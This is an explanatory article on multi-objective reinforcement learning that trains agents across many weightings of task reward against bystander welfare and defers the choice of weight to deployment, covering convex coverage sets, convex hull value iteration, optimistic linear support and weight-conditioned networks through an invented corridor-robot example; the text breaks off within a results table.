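# Multi-objective reinforcement learning that leaves the weight on harm to others until deployment

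## Task reward, bystander welfare and the case for setting the weight late

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from numerical rewards. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each reward has a part for each thing the designer wants, and the parts stay separate during training. This is useful for agents that work around people or other machines, because a designer can score them both on how well they do their job and on how those nearby fare. The two scores often conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Designers usually set this weight before training and build it into the reward. The alternative is to train the agent for many weights and choose one at deployment.

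### Rewards, values and what they leave out

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. The environment is always in some state, which for a delivery robot includes its position, its cargo and the people nearby. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Chance can make the same policy produce different returns in different runs, so a policy's value is its average return. Training searches for the policy with the highest value.

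Because a value is one number, any two policies can be compared, but the comparison ignores whatever the number leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A reward that covers one aspect of the environment is implicitly indifferent to all the others, so a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list in advance everything the robot might break. Amodei and colleagues added that side effects are only a proxy for the real concern, harm to others, so a side effect that everybody welcomes is not a problem.

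That remark suggests scoring the others directly. Bystander welfare is such a score: a number for how well those who share the environment fare, kept apart from the task score. The reward then becomes a vector reward, here a pair of numbers at each step, and the formula for the value stays the same except that it now yields a pair as well. This pair is the value vector: the totals a policy can expect on the task and on bystander welfare. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, recommend this model for altruistic agents, which can treat the interests of the agents around them as objectives, to a greater or lesser degree. (They object to the reverse move, in which researchers treat the competing objectives of one agent as if they were rival agents.)

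### A robot in a shared corridor

A delivery robot carries parcels down a corridor that people also walk through. Suppose it can choose among five policies, which have the value vectors below. The example is invented, the units are arbitrary, and higher is better in both columns.

| Policy | What the robot does | Task | Bystander welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | Drives at full speed and leaves people to get out of the way | 10 | 0 |
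| Yield | Drives on, but slows down and gives way to anyone it meets | 8 | 6 |
| Wait | Enters only when the corridor is nearly empty | 4 | 7.5 |
| Stay out | Never enters the corridor and delivers nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Wander | Gives way, but takes needless detours that put it in people's path | 7 | 5 |

The environment is deterministic, so every run of a policy earns exactly its value vector. Yield earns 8 and 6 on every run. In a random environment, a policy could have the same average by earning 16 and 0 on half its runs and 0 and 12 on the other half.

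One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Yield dominates Wander because it scores 8 against 7 on one objective and 6 against 5 on the other, so there is no reason to choose Wander, however one weighs deliveries against pedestrians. From Rush to Yield, Wait and Stay out, the task score falls at each step and bystander welfare rises, so none of these four policies dominates another. Their value vectors make up the Pareto front, the set of value vectors that no policy can improve on one objective without losing on another.

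Dominance rules out Wander and goes no further. Whether Yield is better than Rush depends on what 6 units of bystander welfare are worth in deliveries, and the value vectors don't contain that information. It has to come from a utility function, which is any rule that turns a value vector into one number expressing how good it is. The simplest and by far the most common is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization:

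score = (1 − w) × task + w × bystander welfare

The bystander weight w ranges from 0 to 1. Rush scores highest at w = 0.1 (9), Yield at w = 0.5 (7), and Stay out at w = 0.9 (9). Wander can't score highest at any weight, because Yield scores higher on both task reward and bystander welfare.

### A weight fixed before training

The fixed-weight method puts this sum into the reward itself. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, made an early and clear statement of it for the case where the second objective is other people's welfare. In their set-up one agent learns, and the others act only after it has finished, each following a fixed policy. Their illustration is a kitchen that students share: what matters to the next cook is the state in which the last one left it. The designer supplies the learner with a set of value functions, each of which rates a final state by the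 return that somebody else could still earn from there, together with a probability for each function. The learner's reward is then

α₁ · r₁ at every step before the last, and

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F at the last step.

Here r₁ is the learner's own task reward and F summarises the prospects of the others in the final state. Alamdari and colleagues call the multipliers α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". They tried three versions of F: the others' expected return, their return in the worst case with nonzero probability, and a version that subtracts for making others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for making them better off. The learner optimises only its own reward when α₂ is 0 and leaves that reward out when α₁ is 0.

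The two coefficients can be expressed as a single bystander weight, w = α₂ / (α₁ + α₂), because dividing both by their sum scales every policy's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If α₁ is 1, then α₂ values of 1, 5 and 25 correspond to weights of 0.50, 0.83 and 0.96.

Alamdari and colleagues varied α₂ in Craft-World, a small grid world in the style of the game Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box, for which it needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. In the preprint version, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also titled *Be Considerate*, each step reduces an agent's reward by 1, and leaving extra wood at the factory for the next agent reduces it by a further 12. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never make its box. With a small positive α₂, the first agent puts the key back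 on its way out, which greatly increases the second agent's reward and reduces its own by little or nothing. At higher settings, the first agent also brings materials to the factory for the second, but it loses a lot of reward and the second gains only a little, so their combined reward is highest at an intermediate α₂.

The preprint also has an experiment in which both agents act at once, and its numbers show how the coefficient works.

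- For α₂ below 1/90 (about 0.011) the learner leaves with the key. It earns −24 and the other agent, locked out of the factory, earns −123.
- Between 1/90 and 1 the learner returns the key, and the scores are −25 and −33.
- Above 1 it lets the other agent use the key first and waits its turn, for −33 and −25.

Returning the key loses the learner 1 point and gains the other agent 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Going second loses the learner 8 points and gains the other agent 8, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1, meaning the other agent's points count for more than the learner's own. These two thresholds produce three behaviours as α₂ ranges from zero to infinity, so most changes to α₂ don't affect what the learner does.

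In another test with a key, the learner collects a parcel from a locked mail room and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents may need it later, but they don't all have access to the same rooms. On the last step, the learner receives a reward of α₂ times the share of those five who can still reach the key. Alamdari and colleagues held α₁ at 1 and trained the learner at three values of α₂. At α₂ = 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which 40% of the others could enter. At 5, it chose a room open to 80% of them, and at 25, it walked to a distant common area open to all. Each step reduces the learner's reward by 1 point. Without discounting, raising access from 40% to 80% therefore offsets less than half a step at α₂ = 1 and two steps at α₂ = 5, while raising it from 80% to 100% offsets one step at 5 and five steps at 25.

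A larger coefficient can also make some agents worse off. In a third grid world, the shortest path to the exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points if someone walks through it. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for the owner cuts across the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 goes around it. An agent with a coefficient of 10 builds a fence, which loses it 50 points and forces a third agent to take the longer path.

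These are toy problems, and in most of them the agent knows exactly what the others want. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Misjudging other people's interests can lead to harm, and some versions of the reward give the agent a reason never to finish. Different agents may also earn rewards on very different scales, which makes a fair coefficient hard to find, so a coefficient of 5 is meaningful only in the grid where it was tried.

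The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the return that follows each action in each state. Most importantly here, the coefficients are part of the reward, and the algorithm uses only the combined number, so each setting of α₂ needed its own training run. Anyone who has the agent trained with α₂ = 5 and then decides that the key should be within everyone's reach has to retrain it.

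Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) set the weight by a rule of thumb in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their method, which inspired that of Alamdari and colleagues, rewarded an agent for keeping later tasks achievable. They gave this extra reward the highest weight at which the agent still completed its current task. For the corridor robot the rule would pick Yield, since any weight high enough to make the robot abandon Yield keeps it out of the corridor. That's a sensible answer, but the rule takes no account of the views of the people who walk there. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) later presented their method, in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, as a way to fit an AI system to people whose values differ, with a separate coefficient for each person or group. The coefficients were still constants in the training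 reward, which is slightly at odds with that aim.

### Five objections, and how many of them a later choice answers

Fixing the weight in advance is also common outside this small literature. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight self-driving publications that described how their rewards were designed. In all eight cases, researchers wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, and adjusted the weights or the terms until the driving seemed satisfactory. Language models now do some of this work. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a language model proposes reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises them based on the results. Most of the proposals are still weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

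Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to fixing the weight before training: the result becomes outdated when preferences change, the search for a good weight is partly blind, engineers have to make decisions that belong to others, the explanations it yields are poor, and it can't express every preference. Suppose that training instead produces the best policy for each weight w, and somebody picks w at deployment. How many of the five objections does this answer?

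Setting the weight late deals fully with changing preferences, at least where the new preference is also a weight. Governments change their spending priorities, and a commuter who normally wants the cheap route may want the fast one on the day of an important meeting. An agent with one built-in weight has to be retrained each time and behaves badly until then, while an agent that already has the other policies just switches. Pathare and Laine (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, report that one trained policy for simulated lorries can switch driving styles without retraining.

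Setting the weight late also removes most of the guesswork. Somebody who tunes weights by hand tries a few, stops at the first acceptable behaviour, and never learns what the other weights would have given, so the result may be arbitrarily far from the best available. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a transmission clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, and the second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies. Even experienced practitioners find tuning hard. According to earlier research that *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) builds on, as few as four weights are surprisingly difficult to set, even in very small environments. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, add that a small change in the weights can produce a drastically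 different policy after retraining. In the corridor robot example, raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts bystander welfare from 0 to 6 because the best policy switches from Rush to Yield, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 changes nothing.

A person who chooses among value vectors still sees only each policy's total scores, not how it behaves. Mone and colleagues built a game in which a submarine hunts for treasure and neighbouring policies on the Pareto front head for opposite sides of the map. If one side were another country's waters, the difference would matter a great deal, but the person could not tell from the two scores.

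Whoever writes the weights into a reward has to guess both what the people affected want and what the weights will do. The second guess is harder than it looks, since doubling the reward for a power station's output need not double the output. Timing is only part of the objection to engineers setting the weights, because Hayes and colleagues think that in important matters this responsibility shouldn't fall to engineers at all. Leaving a weight open until deployment lets someone else set it by looking at outcomes instead of coefficients. It doesn't ensure that anyone else gets the chance, and engineers will still have decided what counts as bystander welfare.

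Keeping rewards separate makes an agent's behaviour easier to explain and check, even if the designer fixes the weight in advance. If a household robot drives into a vase, a single combined value can show only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 lower. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute the estimate or reply that bumping the dog wouldn't matter much. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same case for ethical trade-offs, which a vector reward keeps visible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a robot arm that was meant to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's main reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The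 policy did badly on a second reward, for what a patient would prefer, and a designer who had looked only at the main reward would have missed this.

Choosing the weight later doesn't help with preferences that no weighted sum can express. Somebody might want bystander welfare in the corridor to be at least 7 and, given that, as many deliveries as possible. Wait best satisfies this preference, but it isn't optimal at any value of w. Preferences about fairness between several bystanders can also be impossible to express as a weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues explain that designers can't just build such a rule into the reward, because most learning algorithms rely on the total being a sum of step-by-step rewards, and a rule like "at least 7 overall" can't be broken up into steps.

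A related weakness is that the weight does not guarantee protection for bystanders. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty. At w = 0.5, the corridor robot yields because yielding scores 7 and rushing scores 5. If an urgent parcel raised the task score of Rush from 10 to 15, with everything else unchanged, Rush would win with 7.5. The welfare score of the people in the corridor would then return to 0, even though the weight had not changed.

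## The convex coverage set and how it is computed

If the bystander weight is to stay open until deployment, training has to produce a best policy for every weight someone might choose. For the corridor robot, three of the five policies cover every weight. Larger problems have too many policies to compare one by one, so researchers need an exact definition of which policies to keep and a way to find them without training at every weight.

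### Which policies are worth keeping

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, start from the utility function. Given a type of utility function, the undominated set contains every policy that is best for at least one setting of the weights. If the utility function is a weighted sum, the undominated set goes by the name of convex hull. With two objectives, a policy belongs to the convex hull if there is some w between 0 and 1 at which its weighted sum is at least as high as every other policy's. This condition is harder to meet than freedom from Pareto dominance: Wait is on the Pareto front but outside the convex hull. (Geometers use "convex hull" more broadly. Here it covers only those points that are best for some weight.)

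The convex hull can contain more policies than the robot needs. Suppose the corridor robot had a sixth policy, which gives way only at a blind corner and earns 9 on the task and 3 on bystander welfare. At w = 0.25 it scores 7.5, the same as Rush and Yield, and at every other weight one of those two beats it. It therefore belongs to the hull, but the robot can do equally well without it. A coverage set is a subset of the undominated set that still contains a best policy for every weight, and a convex coverage set is a coverage set for weighted sums. Rush, Yield and Stay out form a convex coverage set. A problem has only one convex hull but can have several convex coverage sets, for example when two policies earn the same value vector and the set can include either.

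The difference becomes large once the robot may act at random. It could toss a weighted coin before each run to choose between Rush and Yield. Every such mixture scores 7.5 at w = 0.25, so the hull has infinitely many members, but the same three policies still cover every weight.

A finite convex coverage set always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. Once w is fixed, the designer can apply it to the reward at each step instead of to the totals, because the weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the weighted sums. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. With S states and A actions in each, there are A^S such policies, and these are enough to form a coverage set. The number needed depends on the environment. In the worst case, every one of these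 policies is best at some weight, but the examples below need between three and six.

Roijers and colleagues warn that the convex coverage set can depend on the state the agent starts in. If a designer computes it for a robot that starts its rounds at night, the set might leave out a policy that is best when the robot starts at noon.

They also describe two ways to use the set. Suppose a public transport system should reduce both travel time and pollution. Economists can put a price on lost working time, and a market sets the constantly changing price of pollution credits. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible, so the planners compute a coverage set once, and a program picks the best policy at each day's price. In other cases nobody can state the weights, for instance when a new train line would spoil a beautiful view. People then look through the policies and choose one. Bystander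 welfare has no market price, so the corridor robot is closer to this second case. Somebody who prefers Yield to the other two policies can choose it without putting a number on w.

### Where the best policy changes

Each policy's score is a straight line in w. Yield, for instance, scores 8(1 − w) + 6w = 8 − 2w. The best achievable score at any weight is the value of the highest line there. Rush and Yield cross at w = 0.25, and Yield and Stay out cross at w = 2/3.

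| Bystander weight | Best policy | Task | Bystander welfare | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Rush | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10w |
| 0.25 to 2/3 | Yield | 8 | 6 | 8 − 2w |
| 2/3 to 1 | Stay out | 0 | 10 | 10w |

Wait comes closest to the top at two thirds, where it is a third of a point short.

The highest of several straight lines is a convex, piecewise-linear function, meaning it is made of straight pieces and its slope never falls as w rises. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal weighted value has this shape in every state. The slope of each piece is the welfare score minus the task score of the policy that is optimal there. With two objectives, raising w therefore never lowers the welfare score and never raises the task score. This holds only for the welfare score as a whole, so one of the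 people it covers may still lose, like the agent in the garden example who had to take a longer path once there was a fence.

Park and colleagues proved that the height of the curve's lowest point is the highest level an agent can reach on all its objectives at once, on average, if it may randomize its behavior. In the corridor, the lowest point is 6.67, at w = 2/3. A robot that follows Yield on five runs out of six and Stay out on the sixth averages 6.67 on both scores.

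The curve makes w awkward to set with a dial. Moving w from 0.3 to 0.6 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.66 to 0.67 cuts deliveries from 8 to 0 and raises bystander welfare from 6 to 10. Both responses are correct, because w only sets an exchange rate, at which one unit of bystander welfare is worth w / (1 − w) units of the task. Going from Rush to Yield gives up 2 units of the task for 6 of welfare, so it breaks even when a unit of welfare is worth a third of a unit of the task. Going from Yield to Stay out gives up 8 units of the task for 4 of welfare, so it breaks even only when a unit of welfare is worth two units of the task.

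The breakpoints also depend on the units. If the designer measured bystander welfare in units that made every value ten times as large, the coverage set would contain the same three policies, but the breakpoints would move to about 0.03 and 0.17. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. A list of the policies with their value vectors is therefore more useful to the person choosing than the weight.

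Training at evenly spaced weights is inefficient because some policies are best over much wider ranges of weights than others. In the experiment by Alamdari and colleagues with two agents acting at once, the learner's behaviour changed at bystander weights of about 0.011 and 0.5. If it were trained at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the learner would leave with the key only at w = 0, and the other ten runs would produce just two behaviours. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives an engineering example in which a sensor must balance the accuracy of a remote estimate against how often it transmits. The same policy was best at every price per transmission from 108.7 to 178.1.

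The number of weight combinations to try also grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six.

### Convex hull value iteration

Value iteration is the textbook method for a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards the designer knows. For each action a in each state s, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows, and it improves the estimates by repeating the update

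Q(s, a) ← average over next states s′ of [ r(s, a) + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ ].

The update uses the largest value in the next state because the agent will choose the best action once it gets there. With vector rewards, there may be no largest value until somebody supplies a weight.

Barrett and Narayanan solved this in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (2008) by storing a set of value vectors for each state and action and replacing the maximum with a pruning step. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, updates each set as follows.

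1. For each possible next state, pool the vectors stored for all the actions available there.
2. Delete every vector that isn't best at any weight.
3. Multiply the remaining vectors by γ and add the reward vector for the current step.
4. If chance decides between several next states, take every combination of one vector from each, average each combination using the probabilities, and prune again.

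The algorithm repeats this for all states and actions until the sets stop changing.

Suppose the corridor robot starts at the entrance, where it can enter, wait for the corridor to empty, or turn back, and that there is no discounting. Inside the corridor it can drive at full speed for (10, 0), give way for (8, 6) or take detours for (7, 5). Pruning deletes (7, 5). At the entrance, the pool then contains (10, 0) and (8, 6) from entering, (4, 7.5) from waiting and (0, 10) from turning back, and pruning deletes (4, 7.5). If somebody later sets w to 0.5, the robot looks up the best score for each action at the entrance. Entering scores 7, waiting 5.75 and turning back 5, so it enters. Inside, giving way scores 7 and full speed 5, so it gives way. If somebody changes w to 0.8 before the next run, the robot repeats the look-up and turns back, without any new learning.

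The algorithm works because, for any fixed w, taking the highest-scoring vector from each set turns the new update into ordinary value iteration for that w. One run therefore gives the same results as running ordinary value iteration separately at every weight.

Barrett and Narayanan tested the algorithm on a game with three objectives, in which an agent collects two kinds of resource and carries them home. Each step onto either of two enemy squares carries a 10% risk of an attack, in which the agent loses everything it is carrying. Six policies were enough to include an optimal one for every non-negative weighting of the three objectives. One of them fetched both resources by going through both enemy squares, and two others avoided the enemies and each brought back only one resource.

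An observer can also infer a person's bystander weight from their choices. If someone whose choices are consistent picks Yield, their weight must be between 1/4 and 2/3, and their choices in other situations can narrow the range further.

Combining and pruning the sets takes most of the extra computation. If each set has n vectors and there are d objectives, a simple version multiplies the work of ordinary value iteration by up to about n^(2⌊d/2⌋), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. With ten vectors per set, the factor is up to about 10,000 for four objectives and a million for six. Faster methods exist for two or three objectives, and Barrett and Narayanan thought that up to about five would be manageable. Permitting fewer weights also reduces the work. If the building's owner ruled out every bystander weight below 0.3, the algorithm could drop Rush.

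The same sets work for agents that learn by trial and error, provided they use an off-policy algorithm. Such an agent learns several policies at once, so it must be able to learn about one policy while following another.

### Optimistic linear support

Diederik Roijers, the survey's first author, and his co-authors took a different approach with optimistic linear support, which runs an unmodified single-objective solver repeatedly, each time at a carefully chosen weight.

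The curve's convexity helps in choosing which weight to solve next. The policies found so far give a lower bound, since the best score at any weight is at least the highest of their lines. The weights already solved give an upper bound, because a convex curve can't rise above the straight line between two of its points. The next weight to solve is where the gap between the bounds is largest, which is always at a corner of the lower bound, where two known policies tie.

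| Solve | Weight | Floor | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | Rush, 10 |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | Stay out, 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Yield, 7 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 6.67 | 8 | 6.67, nothing new |
| 5 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5, nothing new |

The first two solves find Rush and Stay out, which tie with a score of 5 at a weight of 0.5. The best score at both ends is 10, so the ceiling at 0.5 is also 10. Solving at 0.5 finds Yield, whose line creates two new corners. The gap between the ceiling and the best score found so far is 1.33 at two thirds and 1 at 0.25, so the algorithm solves at two thirds first. Solving at these two corners finds no better score, so the algorithm stops after five solves.

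The algorithm can stop there because the floor is straight between neighbouring corners, and so is every policy's line. If an undiscovered policy's line were above the floor anywhere between two corners, it would also be above the floor at one of them, and the solver would have found a better score there. With two objectives and no ties, a coverage set of N policies takes 2N − 1 solves, of which N find a policy and N − 1 confirm a corner.

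The gap is also useful to a designer who runs out of time. After the third solve, the robot already had all three policies. The designer could not yet know this, but would know that a missing policy could not improve the score by more than 1.33 at any weight.

At w = 0, harm to bystanders doesn't affect the choice between two equally fast policies, so the solver might return a version of Rush that frightens people for no benefit. The algorithm would still find the ordinary Rush later, at another corner, but the first version would stay in the set, and anyone who set w to 0 could get it. Using a tiny positive weight instead of 0 prevents this.

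The stopping rule also assumes that the solver finds the best policy at each weight. Training a neural network rarely guarantees this, so a solve that finds no new policy is weaker evidence that none exists. Each solve may also be a long training run, which is one reason to train a single network that takes the weight as an input.

### Moving between neighbouring policies

A newer group of methods solves the problem at one weight and then moves from each policy to its neighbours. Li and colleagues proved the facts that make this possible for finite, discounted problems in which the agent has some chance of starting in any state. If the agent may choose actions at random, the value vectors it can achieve fill a convex shape with flat faces, called a polytope, and each corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy. If the transition probabilities and rewards are drawn at random from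 a continuous distribution, then with probability one, any two corners joined by an edge belong to policies that choose different actions in exactly one state.

The policies at the two ends of an edge differ in one state because edges are straight. Mixing two policies' choices moves the value vector along a straight line if they differ in one state, but the path almost always bends if they differ in several.

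The algorithm uses this to search locally.

1. Choose any weighting in which every objective counts for something, solve the problem once, and put the resulting policy in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue and evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state. Discard those that another one Pareto-dominates.
3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining value vectors together with the current one, and keep the faces around the current policy that belong to the Pareto front.
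4. Add the corners of those faces to the queue if they are new, and return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

Li and colleagues proved that edges connect all the corners of the front and that the small hull in step 3 has the same faces around the current policy as the full polytope. The search therefore finds every corner.

The algorithm needs far fewer comparisons than an exhaustive method. A problem with 8 states and 7 actions has 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 8 × 6 = 48 neighbours. On random problems of about this size with three objectives, the algorithm found every face of the true front. The running time of an exhaustive method rose exponentially with the number of actions. Li and colleagues also compared the algorithm with optimistic linear support on problems with four objectives and 5 or 8 states. Both were fast on the smallest problems, but optimistic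 linear support's running time rose much more steeply as the problems grew.

These were tiny problems, however, and the computation scales differently for the two methods. According to Li and colleagues, optimistic linear support has to solve a complete single-objective problem for each of the N policies, and managing the candidate weights adds work that grows with N². Their own method solves one such problem but evaluates S × (A − 1) neighbours for each policy, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a robot with 100,000 states and 5 actions, this means 400,000 evaluations per policy on the front. Which method is faster depends on how much longer it takes to solve a problem than to evaluate a policy. The new method also needs a complete model of the environment, and Li and colleagues leave unknown environments to future work.

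Rush and Yield differ wherever the robot might meet somebody, so the one-state result implies that a full model of the corridor would almost surely have other policies between them, such as one that gives way only at the doorway. Each would be best over its own range of weights, and the agent would move from Rush to Yield in smaller steps as w changed. The jump from Yield to Stay out could remain, since one decision at the entrance is enough to produce it. Exceptions to the result may be more common in practice than "almost surely" suggests, because designers of test environments tend to use symmetrical layouts and whole-number rewards, which produce ties.

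Luo and Pappas proved similar results for agents that run indefinitely and are judged on their average cost per step, which better describes a robot that works all year. They assume that under any fixed policy the system eventually keeps returning to the same group of states, wherever it started. Neighbouring policies again differ in one state, and a formula gives the mix that reaches any point on the edge between them. Suppose one policy returns to that state every 5 steps and the other every 10. To split time evenly between the two, the agent must choose the first policy on two thirds of its visits, because each choice of the second lasts twice as long.

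In Luo and Pappas's sensor problem, the best policies all transmit once the time since the last successful update reaches a threshold. Each policy has only two neighbours that matter, those with a threshold one step higher or lower, so Luo and Pappas could trace the whole front without solving any decision processes, though few problems have such a simple structure.

Someone who will choose by weighted sum needs only the corners of the front, which optimistic linear support already finds. With two objectives, the rest of the front is easy to add by drawing straight lines between neighbouring corners. With three or more, the corners alone don't show which of the faces between them belong to the front. The new methods also identify those faces.

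### How much more experience an open weight requires

The methods so far mostly assume that the designer knows how the environment works. A robot that has to learn this by driving around needs experience, and if nobody has chosen a weight yet, that experience has to be good enough for any weight chosen later. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, worked out how much more experience this takes. Their example is a self-driving car that has to suit any future passenger, whether they like a steady ride or fast acceleration.

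In their model, the agent first explores without any weights. Afterwards somebody names a weighting, and from the data already collected the agent must compute a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. With S states, A actions, runs of H steps and d objectives, a variant of their algorithm needs at most about

min(d, S) × H³ × S × A / ε²

runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can need fewer than about min(d, S) × H² × S × A / ε² in the worst case, so their method can be improved by at most a factor of about H.

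Leaving the weight open multiplies the number of runs needed by min(d, S), which is 1 for a single objective. The factor is 2 with one task score and one welfare score, and would be 13 if the designer scored twelve people separately. This growth is mild compared with the exponential growth in the computation needed for convex hulls. Precision has a larger effect on the number of runs, since halving ε takes four times as many. The increase from leaving the weight open is small because the weight has no effect on how the corridor works, so what the robot learns about where people walk and how long it takes to stop is equally useful at w = 0.1 and at w = 0.9.

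Wu and colleagues also studied agents that receive a new weighting before every run, possibly from an adversary who picks the hardest one. Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and estimates the transition probabilities from the counts. It then plans for the current weighting, adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions to encourage the agent to explore. The bonus shrinks as the counts grow, but it is large enough that, with high probability, the agent never underestimates the best score for any weighting. Over K runs, the total shortfall compared with an agent that always uses the best policy for each run's weighting grows only with √K, so the average shortfall per run tends to zero.

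No fixed policy can do that. Suppose the people in charge of the corridor robot alternate daily between w = 0.1 and w = 0.9. The best fixed policy is Yield, which scores 7.8 on the first day and 6.2 on the second, when the best possible score is 9 on both. It loses an average of 2 points per run, however long the robot operates.

These guarantees assume that the agent already knows the reward functions and lacks only the transition probabilities. This is reasonable for deliveries, but for bystander welfare it means that the designer has already correctly determined how much each action in each state helps or harms the people nearby.

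A designer might also prefer to leave the definition of bystander welfare open and let others choose it after the exploration. The same formula covers this case, because any reward function on S states and A actions is a weighted sum of S × A simple ones, each of which rewards one action in one state. So d becomes S × A, and the factor min(d, S) rises to S. In an environment with 1,000 states, the factor is 2 if the designer leaves open only the weight on one agreed welfare score, and 1,000 if the designer also leaves open what counts as welfare.

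## One policy that takes the weight as an input

A weight-conditioned policy replaces the separate training runs at each corner weight with one network, which receives the bystander weight along with the state.

### What the network predicts

For each action a in state s, the network outputs a value vector Q(s, a, w). This estimates the totals that follow if the robot takes action a and afterwards acts as well as it can for weight w. The robot then takes the action with the highest weighted score,

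(1 − w) × task part of Q + w × welfare part of Q.

Suppose the corridor robot is at the entrance. At w = 0.5, a well-trained network returns (8, 6) for entering, because the robot would give way once inside. At w = 0.1, it returns (10, 0) for the same action, because the robot would drive at full speed. The value of entering depends on what the robot does next, which depends on w, so applying w only to the network's outputs isn't enough.

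Learning the best possible score on each objective separately and weighting the scores at the end can make the robot choose the wrong action. Entering would have a task value of 10, from rushing, and a welfare value of 6, from giving way, although no policy earns both. At w = 0.7 this impossible pair scores 7.2 and turning back scores 7, so the robot enters, gives way and ends up with 6.6. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tried this method in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that it works only when one objective outweighs all the others.

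### The training loop

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, use the following loop.

1. Draw a weight w at random and keep it for one run.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest weighted score at w, or now and then a random action, to explore.
3. Store the state, the action, the vector reward and the next state in a memory called the replay buffer.
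4. At intervals, draw a batch of stored steps and a batch of new weights. For every pair of a step and a weight, compute a target for the value vector and adjust the network so that its prediction moves towards the target.

The simplest target for a step with reward r and next state s′ is

y = r + γ × Q(s′, a*, w),

where a* is the action with the highest weighted score at w in s′.

The stored reward is still a vector, so the agent can reuse a step under weights other than the one it was using when it took the step. Suppose the robot brakes for a pedestrian, which loses 1 unit of task reward and gains 3 of welfare. The step (−1, 3) is worth −0.6 at w = 0.1, 1 at w = 0.5 and 2.6 at w = 0.9, and the network can learn from all three. Yang and colleagues found that results improved as they drew more weights per update.

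### Three variants of the update

Abels and colleagues designed their conditioned network for an agent whose weight changes while it is still learning. In their test environment, Minecart, the agent sees an image of a cart, a base and five mines. It digs up two kinds of ore, sells them at the base and burns fuel on the way, and the weights represent current prices. Seven regions of the weight space each have their own best policy. The agent has to do well at current prices without forgetting how to act at earlier ones, so for each stored step the method averages the error at the current weight and the error at a randomly chosen past weight.

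They also added a second replay buffer. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest steps, so after a long spell at one weight it holds little that is useful at another. The second, diverse buffer stores whole runs, and they add a run only if its return vector increases the spread of those already stored.

The table gives the average regret per run over the last 250,000 steps of training. Regret is the gap between the best possible weighted score and the score achieved. Each figure comes from 10 repetitions. The weight either jumped every 50,000 steps or drifted continuously.

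| Method | Jumps, ordinary buffer | Jumps, diverse buffer | Drift, ordinary buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network without a weight input | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 |
| A growing set of separate networks | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 |
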